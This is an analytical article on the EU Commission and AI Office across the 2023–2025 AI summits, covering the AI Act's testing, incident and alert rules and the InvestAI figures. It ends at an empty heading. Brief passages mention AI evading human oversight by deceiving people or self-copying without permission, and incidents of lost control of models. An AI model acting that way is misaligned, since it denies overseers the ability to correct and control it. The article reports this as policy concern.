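# The European Commission and the EU AI Office at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

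## The Commission at Bletchley Park, November 2023

The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws, enforces some of them and often speaks for the EU abroad. In July 2026, the head of its digital department delivered the statement for the EU and its member states at a United Nations meeting, the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Member states have given the EU power to make law in some fields, including the single market. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, rests mainly on its single market power. The EU therefore signs international texts on AI alongside member states such as France and Germany, each within its own powers.

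Britain hosted the first in a continuing series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking site, on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second, in Seoul, in May 2024, and France held the third in Paris in February 2025. The first two summits dealt largely with risk. In Paris, European politicians promised to cut red tape, Computer Weekly reported in *AI Action Summit*.

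Ursula von der Leyen has been president of the Commission since December 2019. Margrethe Vestager was its executive vice-president for digital policy from then until late 2024. Henna Virkkunen then took over the digital brief as executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, and still held it in September 2026, when she spoke to Axios for *EU tech chief* (2026). Lucilla Sioli, a career official, directed AI policy in DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, and became the first head of the Commission's AI Office in June 2024.

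### Three comparisons and four pillars

Von der Leyen spoke on the second day, when a smaller group of government leaders met the heads of AI companies. She also met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that morning. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023), they discussed how to understand the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Commission released her speech "as prepared", so what she said may differ in places.

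In *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), von der Leyen left open how soon machines would be able to reason, noting that some people said within five years and others disagreed. She advised learning from three technologies that governments already knew.

Her first comparison was with atomic physics, where the discovery of quantum physics led to both nuclear power and the bomb. Her lesson was that the scientific community must be independent, with the resources to evaluate the risks of AI and the freedom to call them out. This is the loosest of her comparisons, because the physicists who built the bomb worked in secret for a government, and she did not explain what independence would have changed. Her point about resources is stronger, since outsiders can hardly assess a frontier model without substantial computing power. Participants in a roundtable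 on the summit's first day had also remarked on the tiny number of people designing and evaluating AI, according to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

Aviation is a better comparison. Von der Leyen argued that flying became very safe because the industry learned systematically from its mistakes. People in aviation treat reporting an error as responsible conduct rather than failure. Investigators examine each error and publish their findings, and their recommendations are followed up. From this she concluded that the world needed shared safety standards for AI.

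Her third case was cybersecurity, where organisations defend themselves better if they warn one another early. A fast enough alert can prevent the worst of a virus's spread. She said that AI systems also keep changing and that nobody can ever test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers have to act quickly when problems appear, both before and after a model reaches the market. This was a significant admission at a summit whose main practical product was a plan for testing, because if tests always miss some problems, governments also need a way to respond to them. She hoped that systems built on all these lessons would be in place in five years, or late 2028.

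In the second session she turned the lessons into a programme. Earlier in 2023 she had thought of something like the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science, but now she wanted a fuller framework. Jamie Shea's *AI regulation*, an essay for the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, gives a good reason for wanting more than such a panel, which is that the IPCC supplies assessments but no policy, and the world has acted slowly on climate.

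Von der Leyen's framework had four pillars:

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for independent scientists who can evaluate AI systems, with public funding and access to the best supercomputers. She said the EU had already opened two of its supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, to start-ups and testers.

  • Internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety.

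  • A standard procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident that errors or misuse of AI cause.

  • An international system of alerts, which "trusted flaggers" would feed.

The three comparisons produced four pillars because aviation supplied two of them, the standards and the incident reports. Incident reports let others learn from harm that has already happened, while alerts give them a chance to avoid it. The term "trusted flagger" was already in EU law. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms, it means an expert body, and platforms must handle its notices of illegal content first. Von der Leyen did not say who the trusted flaggers for AI would be, what would make an incident "significant", or who would receive the reports.

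### Binding rules and a European AI Office

She based the pillars on a general principle for companies that the more capable a model is and the greater its risks, the more responsibility its developer carries. She wanted that responsibility to be traceable and to form part of the business model. The principle did not quite fit the AI Act as the Commission had proposed it in 2021. That proposal regulated AI mainly by use, so software in a medical device faced strict duties and software in a video game faced almost none. A rule based on capability applies to the model itself, regardless of how customers later use it.

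She argued that company responsibility was not enough. Because public authorities are ultimately responsible for citizens' safety, she said, they need binding rules and powers to intervene, "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". Developers would still act first, with the law as a safeguard if they failed. She compared such rules to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road without stopping it.

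A European AI Office was to hold these powers. She suggested that within the EU it could oversee the most advanced models along the lines of the four pillars. It would work with scientists, help to develop standards and testing practices, and add its own investigations and tests to those of the private sector. It should also be able to act on alerts and make developers take responsibility. Finally, it would be the single enforcer of the common rules for these models in all 27 member states, which she presented as good for business as well as for safety.

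Von der Leyen said the Office should have "a global vocation" and cooperate with similar bodies elsewhere. Addressing Sunak and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, she mentioned the AI safety institutes that their countries had just announced. Neither institute was to have the enforcement powers that she wanted for the Office. The Office's place in the later network of institutes grew out of her wish for international cooperation.

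She used mostly conditional verbs because Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act, and the Office was part of those negotiations.

### What the EU put its name to

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain published on the first morning. Six EU member states took part in their own right: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The EU is also in the list because, under a note at the end of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), "governments" and "countries" include international organisations acting within their legislative or executive competences.

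The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which is close to von der Leyen's principle. They also promised to support a network of scientific research and to build "risk-based policies", while accepting that national approaches might differ. The wording allowed for these differences. Britain could point to the reference to "pro-innovation" regulation, and the EU to the passage on classifying risks under applicable legal frameworks, which is roughly what the AI Act does.

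The Declaration had no legal force and set no tests, thresholds or deadlines. Shea saw it as essentially a commitment to keep talking. Meyer (2023) was more positive in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, and the headline is about right. China, the United States and the EU had not described the danger in the same words before.

A smaller group went further on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not listed. The industry participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, a French firm, was the only one from an EU country. The document is a chair's statement, which Britain issued as a record of what the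 participants had agreed, so they did not strictly sign it. The EU's endorsement is still clear, because in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) the same eleven parties acknowledged the statement as an outcome of the Bletchley leaders' session.

The participants agreed that governments have a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. The tests should cover capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society at large. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where they safely could, and work towards common methods and, in time, common standards.

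The main responsibility for ensuring that models were tested fell to the country where the developer built them, which in 2023 was seldom an EU country. But the participants added that this did not reduce the powers of governments where companies deploy the models. That reservation mattered more to the EU than to Britain or the United States. The EU needed it because the AI Act was to cover models on the European market wherever their developers were based.

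The Commission's second politician at Bletchley was Věra Jourová, its vice-president for values and transparency, who was overseeing digital policy that autumn while Vestager was on leave to seek the presidency of the European Investment Bank. On the first morning, Jourová told the summit that governments had to address AI's present dangers as well as its future ones. British ministers reported in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that participants disagreed about which risks should come first but accepted that work on one kind did not rule out work on the other.

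Jourová could already point to a voluntary scheme of her own. In October she had gone to Japan to launch a consultation on a code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 group of large industrial democracies was drafting (EU Reporter, *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum*, 2023). In a newspaper article that December, *Ficção científica ajuda a regular IA*, Jourová (2023) recalled that she had led the G7 talks for the EU. The article gives less space to the summit than to a man reading Isaac Asimov in a pub near Bletchley. She also described the EU as writing the world's first rulebook for AI. This was an overstatement, because China had adopted a regulation on generative AI in August, and she herself mentioned discussing the Chinese model of legislation in Beijing.

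### A testing institute or a law

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, Britain's own response to frontier AI, on 2 November. It built on a government taskforce that had spent four months assembling its first team. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to work with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. (It is now called the AI Security Institute and belongs to the Cabinet Office.) It could test models and study their risks, but it was not a regulator, as the law firm White & Case noted in *Guardians of the AI Galaxy* (2023). It depended on companies' promises for access to their models. The seven companies that had published safety policies at the government's request volunteered to work with the institute on testing their newest models before release.

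Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended this approach in *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*. She argued that a one-size-fits-all system was bound to fail, and that making the 0.1 per cent of the sector at the frontier safer would help the other 99.9 per cent because customers would trust AI more. Von der Leyen also wanted to concentrate on the most advanced models, so the two sides agreed more about which models to target than their rhetoric suggested. They differed over compulsion, because the Commission planned to make cooperation a legal duty while the British institute relied on companies' promises.

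The obvious objection to the British model is that companies cooperating voluntarily can stop at any time. Some of the criticism came from inside the summit. Donelan chaired the roundtable on what developers should do, and its published summary describes company policies as only a baseline that does not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. Sunak's reply was that government testing already changed the situation, because companies should not be left to "mark their own homework", as he put it when the UK government announced the testing plan.

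Timing was also a good argument for starting with an institute. The Center for AI Safety, in *National Institutions for AI Safety*, invoked the Collingridge dilemma: governments can still steer a young technology but know too little about its effects, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. A testing body gathers knowledge early, so later rules can be based on evidence. Britain could also move fast. The institute's first milestone was to have its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, including some due for release in 2024, whereas Jourová expected the AI Act to apply in full only in 2026. The argument is weaker for having only an institute, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability still needs somebody with the authority to act on it.

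Critics of the Commission's model worried that the law would harm Europe. Cédric O (2023), a former French digital minister and adviser to Mistral, wrote that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act amounted to a de facto ban in Europe on developing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Shea raised the related problem of industrial weakness, arguing that the EU could not settle for regulating American technology, as it had with Google and Facebook.

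The Commission usually answered that regulation would bring legal certainty. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, argued in a European Commission (2023) statement that start-ups need clear rules in order to innovate. Jourová tried to reassure business by saying that solid analysis, not "paranoia", should decide which systems count as high-risk, as the privacy association IAPP reported in *Jourová discusses 'high-risk' label under EU AI Act*. O's charge concerned Parliament's text, which was one of the positions in the negotiation, so it could not settle what the final law would do. Breton's answer was weak for a similar reason, because rules that were still changing gave nobody much certainty. Neither Breton nor Jourová addressed Shea's point, which concerned investment more than law.

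In practice, each side used parts of the other's approach. British ministers told Parliament after the summit that international agreements needed the support of a robust domestic regulatory framework. The Commission relied on the voluntary G7 code while its own law was unfinished. In *Understanding Europe's approach to AI*, Vestager later wrote that such international guardrails protected users until the legal obligations began to apply.

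When von der Leyen spoke, it was unclear how long that would take. *The AI Safety Summit and associated developments* (Heywood, 2023) reported that negotiators had met on 24 October and planned another round for 6 December. They were still divided over foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that von der Leyen wanted the Office to oversee. The December talks lasted 36 hours, by Jourová's account, and ended in a political agreement. At the end of 2023, the member states and Parliament had yet to confirm that agreement, and the European AI Office did not legally exist.

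## The Seoul summit and the founding of the AI Office, 2024

The Commission created the AI Office before the AI Act became law, by a decision of 24 January 2024 that took effect on 21 February. This was less than seven weeks after the December agreement. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) justifies the haste by the need to start preparing for the law as soon as possible. It also echoes von der Leyen's Bletchley speech, since the new body was to "have a global vocation".

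The Commission can rearrange its own departments, but it needs legislation to gain powers over companies. The Office therefore had tasks at first but could not compel developers to do anything. The Council, where member states' ministers vote, gave the AI Act its final approval in the week of the Seoul summit, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots) applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later. This left almost two and a half years between the Office's founding and the date it could first use its main powers.

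### An office inside the Commission

The Office belongs to DG CONNECT and follows that department's annual management plan. It has no legal identity of its own. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, any reference to the Office means the Commission. The commissioners therefore answer for the Office's decisions and can influence them.

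The AI Office has two jobs that can conflict. Under the January decision, it must both enforce the AI Act and speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI to make the EU more competitive. One argument for combining these jobs is that officials who fund AI research are likely to understand the technology better than officials who only read compliance files. But they may also go easy on a European company they have helped to build. The decision also provided little new money. Permanent officials were to come from within DG CONNECT, while an existing EU fund, the Digital Europe Programme, was to pay for other staff and for operations.

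On 29 May 2024, a week after the Seoul summit, the Commission announced the Office's structure and named Lucilla Sioli as its head. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* reported that even Sioli, an EU official since 1997, had expected the formal approval to take longer. The Commission formed the Office largely by reorganising staff who already worked on AI. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) identified their department as the former Department A of DG CONNECT.

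The new structure took effect on 16 June. The European Commission's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* described five units, and Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported who would run them:

| Unit | Head in June 2024 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and compliance | Kilian Gross | Uniform enforcement with the member states, investigations, sanctions |
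| AI safety | Vacant | Systemic risks of very capable models, and ways to test for and reduce them |
| Excellence in AI and robotics | Cécile Huet | Research funding, and support for European generative AI |
| AI for societal good | Martin Bailey | International projects, for example in weather modelling and cancer diagnosis |
| AI innovation and policy coordination | Małgorzata Nikowska | Investment trends, uptake of AI by business, access to supercomputers for start-ups |

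Three of the five units promote AI rather than regulate it. The Commission also planned an adviser for international affairs and a lead scientific adviser, who would guide model evaluations. In mid-June the scientific post was also vacant, so the Office opened without the two people whose work was closest to what von der Leyen had described at Bletchley.

The Commission planned for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. Breton welcomed "140 talented women and men" at the launch, but Kroet reported that the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of them. A year later the Office had more than 100 experts and a sixth unit, for health and life sciences, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

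At the launch, Vestager said the Office would work with developers and scientists to "evaluate and test general purpose AI" and ensure that it served people and upheld European values (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*). In April, she had given a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Robert Oppenheimer once led. There she was most concerned about AI that makes decisions on people's jobs, college applications, loans and medical treatment. She told Axios that dealing first with these "individual existential threats" would give governments a better chance against threats to humanity (*AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer*, 2024). The Office, however, enforces the rules for general-purpose models and only supports the national authorities that supervise most of the uses that worried her.

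### The four pillars in the AI Act

The AI Act includes a version of each of von der Leyen's pillars: independent scientists, testing standards, incident reports and alerts. Most of the duties apply to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the law's category for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm.

The AI Act gives scientists a role through a panel of independent experts. Under *Article 68*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission selects them for their expertise and they support its enforcement work. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission set the panel's working rules in March 2025 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*. By November 2026 the panel had 60 members, most of them academics,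 including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

The panel's members are fairly well protected from pressure, although the Commission chooses them and decides after 24 months whether to renew their terms. But von der Leyen had wanted resources for a whole scientific community, not only a panel of advisers. The January decision requires the Office to cooperate with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, but gives outside scientists no right to computing time, so those who want to examine a frontier model still need resources from elsewhere.

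Testing is the clearest case of the AI Act delivering what von der Leyen proposed in her speech. Developers must first evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as Mishcon de Reya set out in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can then run its own evaluations after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so only if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or the Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses, a power Britain's institute did not have.

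The law leaves the definition of a good test to codes of practice, which the Office organises and which developers, independent experts and civil society groups can help to draft. Neither the Council nor Parliament had originally proposed such codes for models. Negotiators added them during the closed final talks, apparently because France, Germany and Italy had argued in November 2023 for mandatory self-regulation instead of untested rules.

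A developer may follow a code to show that it complies with the law, or follow a European standard once there is one. Otherwise, under *Article 55*, it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The 2024 law also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", in the version at ai-act-law.eu. *Article 56*, as amended in 2026, no longer includes that power, although the Commission may still impose common rules if the Office finds a code inadequate. The codes are less voluntary than the promises at Bletchley, because a developer that ignores them still has to meet the legal duty they cover.

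They are not international, however. The article only requires the Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organises a code. This is partly unavoidable, since an EU law cannot make the United States or China accept a test.

Developers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The reports must include possible corrective measures. Von der Leyen had left open who would receive such reports. The Commission has since published a reporting template, which makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Von der Leyen had admired this attitude in aviation.

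Aviation investigators also publish their findings, and the law differs from her model here. Article 55 places the information developers supply, including trade secrets, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Some secrecy is sensible, because companies would probably report less if competitors could read everything. But other developers cannot learn from an accident they never hear about, and the article does not require even an anonymised summary.

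A separate reporting duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment. In draft guidance on that article, the European Commission (2025) said it was seeking to align its reporting with the OECD's common framework wherever possible. This is the closest the EU's rules come to the worldwide practice that von der Leyen had in mind.

Her system of alerts shrank the most. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the scientific panel to send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. Under the rules reproduced by Springlex (2025), an alert also needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 experts when the panel is at full strength. The Commission may then use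 its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

The majority requirement protects developers from damaging alerts based on weak evidence, but it also slows alerts down, which weakens the early warning that von der Leyen wanted. Under Article 90, an EU panel sends its alerts to the AI Office. The January decision also lets the Office collect complaints and alerts from other people, but neither text gives foreign experts a formal role or obliges the Office to warn other governments.

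In one respect the law has gone further than the speech, which had the Office oversee only the most advanced models. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and the Council made the Office responsible for many products built on general-purpose models. The Office now has exclusive oversight of an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. A typical example is a chatbot whose developer also made its model. The Office also oversees AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in law enforcement and in products such as medical devices that have their own EU safety rules, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. These powers, like the power to evaluate models, have applied since 2 August 2026.

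### What the EU signed in Seoul

Most of the gaps in the AI Act were international, and only agreements with other governments could fill them. The Seoul summit produced three texts related to these gaps. The leaders met online on 21 May 2024 for an hour and 42 minutes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day.

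It is not clear who spoke for the Commission, as no source names its representative on either day. The Italian government's introduction to *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (Meloni, 2024) lists "the Vice President of the European Commission" among the participants in the leaders' session. This could refer to Vestager, then an executive vice-president, but Jourová, who had gone to Bletchley, was also a vice-president. The Japanese ministry lists only the EU, and the ministers' text mentions only a "representative of the European Union". There is no good evidence that Vestager took part.

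The same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley adopted the leaders' declaration. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and calls for national rules that can work together. The leaders also supported the G7 code for AI developers and took note of voluntary safety commitments by companies. The declaration has no legal force and uses mild verbs such as "recognise", "support" and "strive".

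The fourth paragraph of the Seoul Declaration mattered most for the Commission. In it, the leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies". The Office was about to become a supervisory body. The annexed Statement of Intent on AI safety science (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024) is similarly broad. It refers to "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes" that support safety research, testing or guidance. This describes institutions by what they do, so a body that tests models qualifies whether or not it can also fine their developers. The January decision had already given the Office the task of developing methods and benchmarks for evaluating models.

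The Washington think tank CSIS reported in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the EU had suggested its AI Office would serve as its AI safety institute. Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own institutes.

The wording left a practical difficulty. A company might show an institute something in confidence because the institute cannot punish it, but the company may be more careful if the institute exchanges information with a regulator. The Statement allowed for this by providing that governments would share information about models only "as appropriate".

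In the Statement, the eleven parties declared an ambition to develop an international network but set no date, budget or membership rules. They said cooperation "may include" steps such as joint evaluations, shared technical resources and the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents. These steps match von der Leyen's hopes for common tests and incident reports, but only as intentions, and the parties did not promise a system of alerts.

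CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that adding innovation and inclusivity had diluted what made Bletchley distinctive, but it still counted the growing number of institutes and the plan to link them as a substantive result. That seems fair, because a network can't do anything without members, and only Britain and the United States had announced institutes six months earlier.

On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The 27 include five EU member states: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the hosts invited it to the ministers' meeting, but it is not among the 27.

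The ministers' text is more specific about danger than the leaders' declaration. It describes two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or self-copying without permission. The ministers recognised that governments have a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries. They planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on guidelines for safety tests.

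The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The AI Act already had a threshold above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the systemic-risk category, but crossing it only brings extra duties for the developer. The thresholds the ministers wanted are harder to define and more useful to know. The ministers aimed to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

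## The Paris summit and the InvestAI plan, February 2025 to late 2026

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk by then, but the statement governments adopted in Paris contains none. Von der Leyen brought two of her executive vice-presidents, Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, who is responsible for industrial strategy. According to the European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné* (2025), all three were to join French president Emmanuel Macron's meeting of European leaders and company heads at the Élysée Palace on 10 February. Von der Leyen told the meeting that Europe had delivered vaccines in the pandemic and promised that it would "also deliver on AI" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*).

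### A speech about the race

In her main address the next day, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), von der Leyen rejected the view that Europe had started too late. "The AI race is far from over," she said, because the frontier keeps moving and industry has only just begun to adopt AI. She wanted Europe to concentrate on adoption, which was sensible because European manufacturers have data and know-how that American AI companies lack. But this focus fits awkwardly with her largest announcement, a set of computing centres for training very large models, because that is a bid to compete at the frontier.

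She described a "distinct European brand of AI" that applies the technology to complex industrial tasks, brings together people from different countries and sectors, and embraces open source. However, the best-known open models at the time came from Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

Her model for the computing centres, which she called AI gigafactories, was CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Scientists from many countries share CERN's particle accelerator, the world's largest, because none of them could build one alone. She said that researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would likewise work together in the gigafactories, and that companies could pool their data.

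Von der Leyen said much less about safety in Paris than she had at Bletchley. She credited the earlier summits with laying the groundwork for AI safety, then turned to "action". She did not mention the four pillars of her Bletchley speech or the AI Office. She defended the AI Act mainly as a convenience for business, with one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones. She added that safety was in the interest of business, but promised to "cut red tape".

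This change is defensible, because in 2023 she was arguing for a law that did not yet exist, while by February 2025 the AI Act was in force and its first bans had applied for nine days. But the rules for the most capable models would not apply for another six months, and the code of practice that would explain them was unfinished.

The timelines she mentioned had also shortened. At Bletchley she had said that some people expected machines to reason within five years. In Paris she said that some expected models to approach human reasoning "within a year's time". If correct, this forecast meant that governments needed tests and alerts sooner, but she used it to introduce a call for Europe to speed up.

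In a budget speech that May she went further and presented the forecast as the general expectation. More than 70 AI scientists wrote to her in November 2025 asking her to retract it, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" from technology companies and asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence. The letter soon had more than 200 signatures. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission was relying on the views of American technology executives. After AI's progress in 2026, the forecast looks much more plausible than it did to the signatories. Their complaint about evidence is stronger, because von der Leyen had said at Bletchley that independent scientists should assess AI.

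### Virkkunen's sessions and the Paris statement

The AI Office took part in the summit through Virkkunen. It coordinated two sessions on the Monday, both listed on her programme in the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025). One was a panel on AI governance, where she was to report on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups were helping to draft. The Commission stressed that the code would add no obligations to those already in the AI Act. The other session was a workshop on "AI Champions and AI Factories". AI factories are centres that give companies and researchers access to the EU's public supercomputers for AI work.

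The pairing matched the Office's two tasks of enforcing rules and promoting European AI. Virkkunen's programme on the Tuesday was mostly promotional. She was scheduled to speak about Europe's talent and supercomputers at Station F, a large start-up centre in Paris, and to meet ministers and business leaders.

The EU and some 60 other parties, including China and India, signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The statement calls for AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and covers access for poorer countries, competition, jobs and energy use. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but does not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. Like the earlier declarations, it has no legal force.

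The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government, which had started the summits, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The EU signed, which required little change on its part because it already had a binding law on most of these subjects.

### Vance's criticism and the loosening of EU rules

The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the burden that the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, place on American companies. Macron also wanted lighter rules, and said Europe would simplify its approach because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world" (quoted in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*,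 2025). DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, concluded that competition had become the main concern of EU leaders. Bortoletto wrote in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* (2025) that Brussels appeared to be aligning itself with Washington.

The Commission's work programme for 2025, dated 11 February, listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. It said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states. Axel Voss, the MEP leading Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

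Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, because officials must have prepared the programme before he spoke. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that week that the Commission was cutting rules to make Europe more competitive, not because of American pressure. Her explanation is plausible, since European companies had been asking for simpler rules for some time, but the Commission may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new administration in Washington. People harmed by AI still have some protection under a separate EU law on defective products, which covers software, including AI, and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

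A bigger change followed in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that later widened the AI Office's oversight. The law also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, originally due on 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This was a real difficulty, but the delay also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

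The Omnibus loosened some rules, but Parliament and the member states also used it to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It left the start of enforcement for general-purpose models at 2 August 2026, so the EU kept to its timetable for the frontier models that the summits had discussed, but it delayed the rules for the everyday decisions that Vestager had considered more urgent.

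### Where the €200 billion came from

Von der Leyen's best-known promise in Paris was to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of it through a private group called the EU AI Champions Initiative. More than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral AI, had announced the group the day before, Fortune (2025) reported. The Commission's InvestAI initiative would "top up" the pledges with €50 billion, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories.

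The Commission used the name InvestAI for the €50 billion in the speech, but the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) applied it to the whole €200 billion, making a private pledge part of a Commission programme within a day. The announcement does not explain how to check whether the companies had invested the money, or whether they would have invested it anyway. It also does not itemise the €30 billion of the original €50 billion that lay outside the gigafactory fund.

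None of the money in the announcement was clearly new public money. The Commission's initial contribution was to come from existing programmes: Digital Europe, the research programme Horizon Europe, and InvestEU, which guarantees private investments. Member states could add money from their cohesion funds, which the EU provides mainly for its poorer regions. The €20 billion fund was meant to be only partly public, with the EU budget taking on some of the risk to attract other investors. Redirecting existing money to AI still reflected a decision about priorities, but the phrase "top up" implied additional money.

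Von der Leyen also said the EU was investing €10 billion in AI factories, "the largest public investment for AI in the world", and that this was "not a promise" but already happening. She said the EU had set up 12 factories, but it had selected only seven at that point, with €1.5 billion of EU and national money, and did not expect to decide on the next group until March. By June 2026 there were 19 factories in 16 countries, and slides from the supercomputing body EuroHPC JU put the investment in them at €2.6 billion, about a quarter of the figure she gave in Paris. The €10 billion may have included supercomputers and other spending not covered in the slides, but the Commission's announcement does not break it down.

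The claim to a world record depends on what counts as public investment. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China had promised at least one trillion yuan, roughly €130 billion, in finance for China's AI industry over five years. Much of that is lending rather than government spending. The claim is easier to defend if only government grants and purchases count, but a comparison that leaves out state banks is a poor measure of China's public effort.

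### From four gigafactories to seven

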